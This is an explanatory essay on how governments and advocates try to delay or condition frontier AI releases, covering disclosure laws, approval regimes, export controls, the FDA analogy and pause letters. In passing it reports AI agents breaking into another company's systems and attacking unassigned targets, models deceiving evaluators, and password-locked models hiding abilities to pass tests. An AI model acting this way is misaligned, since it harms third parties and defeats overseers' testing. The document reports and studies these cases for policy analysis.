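# How policymakers and political advocates try to hold back premature releases of powerful AI

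## How governments can hold back an AI release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies build these models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States, and each company mostly decides for itself when to release a new one. A release is premature if it happens before the tests, safeguards or rules needed to keep the model's risks acceptable are in place. Much of the dispute is about what counts as acceptable and who gets to decide. Since 2023, politicians, officials and campaigners in several countries have tried to limit the companies' control over releases by delaying them, attaching conditions to them or, occasionally, stopping them.

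Policymakers in the United States have had limited success in holding back AI releases. *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Tam's late 2026 overview from the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes federal policy as largely voluntary. Members of Congress have proposed mandatory audits, pre-release testing and shutdown powers, but none of these proposals has become law. California's disclosure law has been in force since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028.

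### From training run to general release

Developers train a model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the numbers (the weights) that determine how the model behaves. A government can act at this stage by controlling who may buy or rent the chips, or by imposing duties on developers whose training runs exceed a given size. California took the second approach. Its law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The size of a training run is only a proxy for the model's danger, but a regulator can know it before anyone has tested the model.

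The company then deploys the model internally, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Safeguards are often weaker at this stage. Employees may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and the company may let the model change its code or launch further training runs. Outsiders see almost none of this, because customers and independent researchers don't have access to the model. A government could require reports or send inspectors, as the US nuclear regulator does at power plants. California's law requires large developers to file summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, but Kwon and Casper point out that the state doesn't receive the underlying test data and can't independently verify the summaries. The Artificial Intelligence Risk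 Evaluation Act, a federal bill they examined, has no enforcement mechanism for systems that are only used internally.

That gap matters because an AI system can harm outsiders before it is released. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that the most advanced systems will always be used first inside the companies that build them, and that competition may lead companies to keep more of them in-house.

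The next step, pre-deployment evaluation, is testing a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. A government can leave this to the company, require it, do some of it itself, or forbid release until the results are good enough. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary version, in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other "trusted partners". The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough in cyber operations to be covered.

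Few developers now release a model to the public straight after testing. In a staged release, a company first gives the model to a small vetted group and widens access later. OpenAI recently did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the model went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying users and outside developers to follow within days, while the strongest cyber functions stayed with a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI chose that sequence itself, but a government could impose one, approve the members of the first group, or set the condition for moving to the next. Something close to this happened in June 2026, when OpenAI restricted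 GPT-5.6 to a limited preview at the US government's request. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), traces the episode from the preview on 26 June to press reports of a government go-ahead on 8 July.

After general release, a government can still demand incident reports, impose fines or order a withdrawal. A company that runs the model on its own servers can comply with a withdrawal order by switching the model off, but a developer that has published the weights cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

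### The levers

Disclosure duties require a developer to publish or file information about a model's risks and how it is managing them. In California, a large developer must publish a report on a new model's capabilities, limits and safety assessments before deploying it. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A disclosure duty delays a release by about as long as it takes to write the documents, and a developer whose report is alarming may still release the model.

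In an independent audit, an outside body checks a developer's safety claims. The law can require an audit, as it will in Illinois, or developers can agree to one. Six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An audit holds back a release only if another rule requires the developer to pass it first, and a yearly compliance audit isn't tied to any particular launch.

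An approval regime supplies that condition. The product stays off the market until a public authority approves it, so the developer has to make the case for release, and the authority can block it by doing nothing. Most rich countries regulate medicines this way. A moratorium is blunter because it halts a whole class of training or release for everyone, for a fixed time or until some condition holds, without examining individual models. Companies sometimes impose small moratoriums on themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped new model training for two weeks after the July incident.

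Liability makes developers pay only after their models have injured people or damaged property, but the prospect of paying is supposed to make them careful beforehand. This works tolerably for harms of ordinary size but much less well for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, since no court can collect the difference.

Officials can issue an emergency shutdown order only after they see a sign of danger, but they can act before the damage spreads. A bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026 would require developers to keep the technical means to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) puts the penalty for defying an order at up to $20 million a day.

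Export controls require a licence before anyone sends listed goods, software or technology abroad. They are meant to keep these items from foreign adversaries, but they can also hold back a domestic release, because foreigners can use an online service that is open to everyone. The US Commerce Department applied them to two Anthropic models in June 2026, and the models then became unavailable to the public.

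Limits on computing power act earliest, because training a frontier model takes a great many chips. The United States, for example, already restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent the same chips in data centres in third countries. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on such rentals, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or some twenty other countries. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", the rule's measure of chip capacity. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch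 estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

The control can also apply to chips already installed in data centres. A data centre that was serving such customers before the rule came out has 90 days to obtain a licence, and one that starts later needs permission first. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt. The bureau added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for US-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. It is uncertain whether the bureau has the authority for all this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, and it had lobbied Congress for a statute to change this.

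The rule applies based on who is training a model, regardless of whether the model is ready, so an American developer with an untested model is free to continue. It is relevant here because it shows that a government can count computing power, set a threshold and make companies check their customers against it.

### Who decides and who advises

In the United States, a binding permit system would have to start with legislators, who write the statutes. Just Security, a legal journal, argued after the June order that the president could not have made preclearance mandatory without existing statutory authority or a new law, and that courts would quickly have stopped him if he had tried. Executive officials use the powers they already have, such as export licences, and make requests that companies find hard to refuse. Technical staff inside government design and run the tests. They rarely make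 the final decision, but the threshold they propose determines which models need one.

Appointed expert panels write reports that legislators can borrow from. California's law follows the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which proposed that the state "trust but verify" by letting companies design their own risk management and giving public bodies the means to check it. Political advisers can influence a leader directly, sometimes without holding formal office. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump backed out of signing a stronger version of his AI order a few hours before the signing planned for 21 May 2026, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Outside advocates include campaign groups, think tanks and the companies' own lobbyists.

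People move between these jobs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026; lead writer Scott Singer), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, lists where its contributors have gone since working on it. One now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another is at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI.

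In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes "issue advocates", who try to narrow a decision-maker's choices, often to one preferred outcome, from "honest brokers", who try to clarify or expand the options and leave the choice to the decision-maker. He compares honest brokers to a travel website, which lists flights without telling anyone where to go. If asked about a worrying new model, an honest broker would set out the likely consequences of a disclosure duty, a staged release, a three-month delay and a ban. An issue advocate would argue for the ban, or for leaving the company alone.

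Pielke thinks both roles are legitimate and that a democracy needs both. He objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who presents a political preference as what the science shows. He also doubts that one person can be an honest broker on a heated question, and would give the job to a committee. The distinction is useful for AI because much of the technical knowledge belongs to people who work for the developers or have spent years warning about them. Whether or not the adviser admits it, a politician who hears from only one is probably hearing from an advocate.

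### Early control and late knowledge

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma facing anyone who wants to hold back a technology. Early on, a society can still steer the technology but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers constantly cite this dilemma but neglect his proposals for dealing with it. Collingridge recommended making decisions that people could correct cheaply later, rather than trying to predict harms better. He proposed keeping several technical options open, preferring designs that tolerate mistakes, and being wary of a few very large units that depend on specialised, costly infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its few developers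 and enormous data centres, looks much like the kind of technology he was wary of.

Unlike publishing a model's weights, a staged release is correctable in his sense, since the company can stop widening access when something goes wrong. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, similarly urges governments to make "radical" efforts to preserve their options in case AI transforms society.

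Ziosi and colleagues describe the AI version of Collingridge's dilemma as an "evidence dilemma": hasty rules may entrench policies that don't work, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They favour laws like California's because disclosure produces evidence for better laws later. This is a reasonable response to ignorance, and AI is in one way easier than the general case, because testers can look for some dangers before release. But disclosure doesn't give governments more time to act, and if the decisive evidence is the disaster itself, it comes too late. Legislatures also tend to act late, often passing a new law only after a sudden, visible harm has briefly made it possible.

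The argument for early restraint is therefore mainly that a company can release a delayed model later, while some harms are permanent. The known delays have also been short, twelve days for GPT-5.6 and a few weeks for Astra, though nobody has shown that either prevented any harm. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants governments to have powers ready in advance, including mandatory incident reporting, authority to investigate and access to information about internal deployment, because LawAI believes companies' voluntary reports have proved insufficient.

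### The case against early restraint

Delaying a release also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. The June order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate, because these institutions have to defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks. Holding back such a model leaves them without it for longer. The consultancy Stratfor says in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that limits on release could also slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

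Regulators may also misjudge the risk. A computing threshold can catch a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one. Officials who would be blamed for a disaster, but not for a delayed cure, have reason to be too cautious. Once a rule exists, companies and agencies organise themselves around it, which makes it hard to remove. This is Collingridge's problem applied to regulation instead of technology.

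Regulators can also be captured, meaning that they come to serve the firms they oversee. Large developers can afford compliance staff and have expertise that officials lack. The White House finished its framework for reviewing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, and a small competitor that hasn't seen the framework can hardly prepare for the review. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objects that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones, while open-source developers were largely left out.

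Groups that agree on little else worry about giving officials power over AI releases. The free-market James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which could come to include limits on speech. The left-leaning Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) contends that the administration itself does not know what a developer would have to do to satisfy it.

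These last objections are more to unchecked discretion than to restraint itself. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. Written rules of that kind would help prevent favouritism and secrecy. They would do little to prevent misjudgments of risk, and might make them worse, because statutes change more slowly than models. Officials with unchecked discretion can keep up with the technology, but they can also abuse their power.

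## The 1962 drug law and the disaster that preceded it

The United States has required explicit government approval for new medicines since 1962. People who want a similar rule for AI often point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that grants this approval. The FDA gained its power over drug sales in two steps, in 1938 and 1962. Each time, Congress already had a reform bill before it but passed the bill only after a drug had killed or maimed many people.

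### The 1937 poisonings

By the 1930s, the food and drug law of 1906 was widely considered obsolete, but the bill to replace it stalled in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's history. In June 1937, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, normally used as antifreeze. Massengill checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, and sent out 633 shipments.

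Nobody tested the elixir for toxicity, and the law didn't require anyone to. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, notes that medical journals had already linked the solvent to kidney failure, and that a few simple animal tests would have shown the mixture was lethal. The elixir killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles, and with local officials they recovered over 234 of the 240 gallons. The FDA could seize the product only because the name "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to seize it.

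President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. Companies now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it if the agency did not object within 60 days. Reviewers therefore had to find any problem quickly. By the FDA's count, it received about 13,000 applications by 1962, or more than 500 a year.

### Kefauver's bill and Kelsey's refusal

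Senator Estes Kefauver became known for his televised hearings on organised crime and then went after the steel and car industries, according to the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy. In 1959 he turned to drug companies. He complained mainly about high prices and extravagant advertising, and he introduced a bill to enforce truth in labelling and marketing. Congress still hadn't passed it when thalidomide became news in 1962.

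Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. The Merrell company applied to sell it in the United States as Kevadon, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* says that it was one of her first assignments there and that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug. Kelsey found the safety evidence more anecdotal than clinical. According to Global Health NOW, she pressed the company for more data until it became clear that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application. Kelsey could hold the drug back without proving it was dangerous, as long as the company hadn't shown it was safe. But under the 1938 law, the drug would have been cleared automatically if she had stopped objecting.

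Her refusal kept thalidomide off the American market, but the company had given it to 1,200 doctors without the FDA's knowledge. Some of them were treating pregnant women. About 20,000 American patients took the drug, and the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* calls this an unregulated clinical trial. The FDA links the drug to 17 deformed infants in the United States, while the worldwide total exceeds 10,000. The approval rule covered sales but left experimental use largely unregulated. An AI law that only covered public release would have a similar gap for internal use and limited previews.

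Kefauver reintroduced his bill with new provisions, which the FDA had drafted to prevent another thalidomide. Both houses of Congress passed it unanimously on 2 October 1962, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* lists the main changes:

- The FDA got 180 days to review an application, and a company could no longer sell a drug until the agency had approved it.
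- Companies had to prove that a drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled" clinical studies whose subjects had given informed consent.
- After release, companies had to report serious side effects.
- The FDA had to go back over the drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone and check whether they worked.

The same law let the agency set manufacturing standards, made factory inspections regular and gave it control of prescription drug advertising.

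### Why the bill passed in 1962

Political scientists have terms for this sequence. John Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that mostly flow separately: problems people worry about, proposals specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes the public mood and who holds office. A policy window is the short period when all three meet and a law can pass.

A sudden disaster, which Thomas Birkland calls a focusing event, can open the policy window. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on his work define a focusing event as one that is actually or potentially harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, only some of which led to new policies.

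Drug regulation has had failures of this kind too. In 1937 the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, complained that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for years. He also listed liver damage from cinchophen and poisonings from radium preparations. None of these harms had moved the bill through Congress. They were slow and scattered, whereas the sulfanilamide deaths came within weeks and had one obvious cause. Counting only the disasters that produced laws would overstate the political effect of disasters.

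The 1962 law also shows how much the response to a disaster depends on which proposal is ready. Kefauver had been trying to make drugs cheaper and advertising more honest. Thalidomide gave his bill a new purpose and many new supporters. The requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide, which was unsafe and which Kelsey had already blocked using her existing power over safety. Advocates of AI restraint and their opponents therefore both have a reason to draft bills they can't pass yet.

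### What voters reward

One possible reason governments wait for a disaster before acting is that voters give politicians little credit for preventing one. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined US data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparation. They also estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevents about $15 of future damage. If both findings are right, governments underinvest in preparation because it doesn't win elections, and the public suffers more damage later.

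The finding is contested. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* contends that voters are more interested in preparedness than earlier research suggested, and cites a range of $4 to $15 in damage avoided per dollar spent. Both claims could be true, since voters may value preparedness without noticing which politician paid for it. Flood defences are also very different from AI, because officials can estimate what a flood defence is worth from long records of floods, and nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes.

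Kelsey is a partial exception, because she got credit for prevention and was standing nearby when Kennedy signed the law. But thalidomide was on sale in other countries, so Americans could see what she had spared them. If the United States holds back a model that no other country has, people will see the delay but will have no such comparison to show whether it prevented a disaster.

### An FDA for AI

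Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable AI projects and set tests that models must pass before deployment. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing framework that September. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, compared the administration's planned AI order to the FDA about three weeks before Trump called off the signing in May 2026.

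Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, argues that the comparison to the FDA was wrong from the start. The draft was voluntary and would have had the National Security Agency evaluate models in secret. Trump then pulled it because he thought it might slow American companies, whereas the FDA can't pull a drug approval rule for that reason. The order he signed in June cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30 and states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing (Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). On paper, the order is weaker than the 1938 drug law, which let the FDA refuse drugs.

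Stronger versions remain popular among prominent people in the field. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for FDA-style approval in October 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, with legal power to block unsafe models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed something closer to FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices Wall Street under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass the body's tests to enter the US market. Several bills in Congress would also let officials block a model, but none has passed.

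Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA's power, and Carson Ezell examined in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) whether drug-style approval would work for AI. They see an "inapposite mapping" between AI and the "large samples and well-defined risks" of approval regulation, as quoted in Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024). A drug is a fixed compound, so a company can give it to thousands of patients at a known dose and count the recoveries, heart attacks and deaths. The FDA can also compare the results with decades of data on other drugs.

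An AI model is harder to test than a drug because the developer may update it after release, and users can connect it to tools that the testers never saw. The same model might write poems for one customer and look for security flaws for another, so a trial has no single outcome to measure. If one skilled criminal among millions of users could cause a catastrophe, a trial with a few thousand ordinary users would probably miss the danger. Carpenter and Ezell also raise the "Lucretius problem", the false belief that future harms can't be much worse than past ones.

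Unlike drugs, AI models may behave differently because someone is testing them. Salvador cites experiments in which language models deceived their evaluators, and others in which researchers "password-locked" a model so that it imitated a weaker one until someone supplied the password. A dishonest developer could use password-locking to get a dangerous model approved.

Salvador nevertheless thinks approval regulation is promising, and draws mainly on aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before a large training run. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. He points out that the regulator would have few applications to review, because only a handful of companies can afford such runs. But he says the list of requirements is unlikely to be reliable without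 much more research. The FAA can require that the expected number of casualties from a rocket launch not exceed 0.0001, but nobody can calculate such a number for a language model.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) would apply FDA-style checks mainly to particular uses of AI, where a regulator can ask whether a product does its job safely. For general-purpose models, it says that listing the possible harms in advance may be intractable. It also quotes the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who observes, in effect, that people didn't know much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. This is a good but partial reply to the complaint that AI lacks the evidence drugs have. Much of the drug evidence exists because the law required it, but scientists in 1937 already knew how to test a liquid for poison, and AI researchers don't yet have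 a comparably reliable test for some of the dangers they worry about most.

An approval rule gives a regulator leverage over companies even without good tests. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies earn more from their newest products, so they have to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. Salvador thinks the same is true of AI, because competitors overtake each frontier model within a year. The AI Now Institute considers approval before sale potentially the most powerful point of intervention, because large technology companies can treat fines as a routine expense.

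The institute quotes critics such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who say AI licensing would lead to "technological stagnation". The institute itself concedes that the FDA's requirements limit competition between drug companies.

Approval also needs a standard that applicants can aim for. In June 2026, a former White House staffer predicted in the newsletter essay *What Should Be Done* that without one, officials would refuse every request to release a model to the public. Officials reportedly cleared GPT-5.6 about two weeks later, before the White House had finished its review framework. Without a standard, officials can evidently be lenient as well as strict, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

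### What an imperfect test would do

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that developers release 20 frontier models a year, one of which is dangerous, and that a regulator's test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, the test stops 0.8 dangerous models a year (80% of one) and 1.9 safe ones (10% of nineteen). About 70% of the models it stops are safe, because most models are safe. It still lets a dangerous model through about once every five years.

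The results deteriorate in different ways depending on how the test gets worse:

| Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Dangerous models stopped a year | Safe models stopped a year | Share of stopped models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.8 | 1.9 | 30% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 21% |
| 80% | 30% | 0.8 | 5.7 | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5% |

Whether a test is worth having depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The first test does more good than harm if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 2.4 times as bad as stopping a safe one (1.9 divided by 0.8). For the third test, releasing a dangerous model has to be about seven times as bad. People who expect a catastrophe will accept either test because they think the ratio is in the thousands or more, while people who expect ordinary software faults may accept neither.

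The last test is no better than a coin toss. Using it does more good than harm only if releasing a dangerous model is more than 19 times as bad as wrongly stopping a safe one, and in that case banning all 20 models would be better still. Without a test that can tell dangerous models from safe ones, a regulator is choosing between a ban and no rule at all, which is why the measurement problem matters so much to the case for approval. A model that hides its abilities from testers makes the problem worse, because it lowers the catch rate for the models the test is meant to find.

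The change from the 1938 rule to the 1962 rule matters most when the regulator can't review every product in time. Suppose it has the staff to apply the first test to only ten of the 20 models, chosen at random. If untested models go on sale after a deadline, as drugs could before 1962, the regulator stops 0.4 dangerous models and about one safe one a year. If untested models have to wait, as drugs have since 1962, it holds back 0.9 dangerous models and more than ten safe ones. The stricter rule gives companies a strong reason to want a better-staffed regulator. Drug companies now pay fees that fund the FDA's reviews. The AI Now Institute criticises this arrangement because the agency has to account for its budget to the companies it reviews.

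## Open letters calling for a pause, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, people worried about frontier AI have used open letters to ask for more time, which sounds simpler than an approval regime. In March 2023 they asked developers to stop training more powerful models for six months. In October 2025 they asked for a ban on superintelligence, and in July 2026 employees of the AI companies asked the US government to prepare the means for a slowdown.

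### Six months without training, 2023

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came out on 22 March, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key developer. If the labs didn't agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter also asked governments for liability rules, more public money for safety research and new regulators, according to Fortune (2023).

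The organisers quoted OpenAI's statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast their computing power grew, and said that this point had come.

The request was fairly narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explain that it applied to a very small pool of developers and exempted most research and all products already on the market. But the threshold for which models it covered was loose, because the letter refers to "more powerful" models and the FAQs to "larger" ones, and a company can make a model more powerful without making it larger.

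The letter collected 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. None of the large developers stopped training, and no government required them to. Musk launched a competing AI company, xAI, later that year.

### A ban with conditions, 2025

The Future of Life Institute published a much shorter and more drastic statement on 22 October 2025. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported it. Superintelligence here means AI vastly more capable than humans. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that the statement called for a global ban, not another temporary pause.

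The burden of proof falls on those who want to go ahead, as under the 1962 drug law. But the statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether scientists agree or the public has consented. It also isn't addressed to anyone, although only governments could enforce a prohibition.

Leaving out the details probably made the letter easier to sign. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. No government has enacted the ban. The White House's accord with six companies eleven months later has "Super Intelligence" in its title, but it doesn't prohibit anyone from building superintelligence.

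Supporters of the statement also cite public opinion. In a comment on plex's forum post about the appeal, *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), one supporter listed poll results in which 64% of respondents wanted superhuman AI to wait until it was proven safe and 5% supported fast, unregulated development. These results measure how many people agree with an idea, not how much they would give up for it. A politician can ignore a view that 64% of voters hold if nearly all of them choose candidates based on prices or immigration. To find out whether AI restraint wins votes, a pollster would have to ask people to rank it against the other issues that decide their vote.

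### A request from inside the companies, 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, was signed by the people building the models. It asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development means using AI systems to do the research that produces the next AI systems. The signatories thought that companies might be close to this, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results.

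The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, saying that AI research may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

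The timing helped, because OpenAI had disclosed the July break-in by its agents a week earlier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that he later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

But the letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so a chief executive could sign it without changing any launch dates. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed but added that he would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved. Although employees were asking the government to organise a slowdown, some legislators also wanted the labs to act themselves. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead sponsors of three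 state AI safety laws called on the labs to work together to prevent a catastrophe.

### Why no company slows down first

Suppose two companies, A and B, are building similar models. Each would prefer that both took more time over safety, but each also fears losing customers and investors to the other. The table gives made-up scores for how A does in each case, and B's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

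| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4 | 1 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

A does best by matching B's choice, because slowing down gives A 4 instead of 3 if B slows down, and racing gives A 2 instead of 1 if B races. Both companies would therefore slow down if they trusted each other, and both race if they don't, even though racing leaves each with 2 instead of 4.

With these scores, A should slow down only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If slowing down alone would ruin A, giving it a score of −3 instead of 1, A would have to be at least 83% sure that B would slow down too. Such confidence is harder to reach with more competitors. If A has four rivals and thinks each is 80% likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all four will is only 41%.

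Inspections can solve this version of the problem because they give each company a reason to trust the others. They aren't enough if racing alone is so profitable, scoring 5 for example, that A would race even if B slowed down. That is a prisoner's dilemma in the strict sense, because A races whatever it believes about B. Someone has to change the scores, and a fine worth more than one point on any company that races would do that. Companies can't fine each other, which is a reason to involve a government.

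Competing companies can't safely agree in private to slow down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that the labs already worried that working together on safety would attract antitrust regulators. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output. If the court saw no purpose beyond that restriction, the agreement would be illegal however good the safety reasons were. If the limit was part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. The firm thinks a judge would look much more favorably on a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, than on a promise to slow down together. But the research promise would let the companies keep racing each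 other.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay whose title came from the employees' letter. He argued that companies had to slow how quickly they made models more capable, because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and the agents in the July incident had attacked targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

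He still thought the 2023 pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do cheat and deceive, so researchers can study that behaviour, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair point about research, but it also illustrates Collingridge's dilemma, since less money was at stake in the race in 2023, when researchers had less to learn from a pause.

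Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they could check its training and safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where antitrust law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

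The second step would affect releases most directly. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei favoured checkpoints over an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a defined level of capability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before deploying it or developing it further.

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too. A day later he said companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward". Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* notes that he linked it to his company's own proposal for an industry standards body. The Indian Express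 also quotes Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who backed independent auditors but wanted open-source models to thrive alongside closed ones, so that a few entities wouldn't control the technology.

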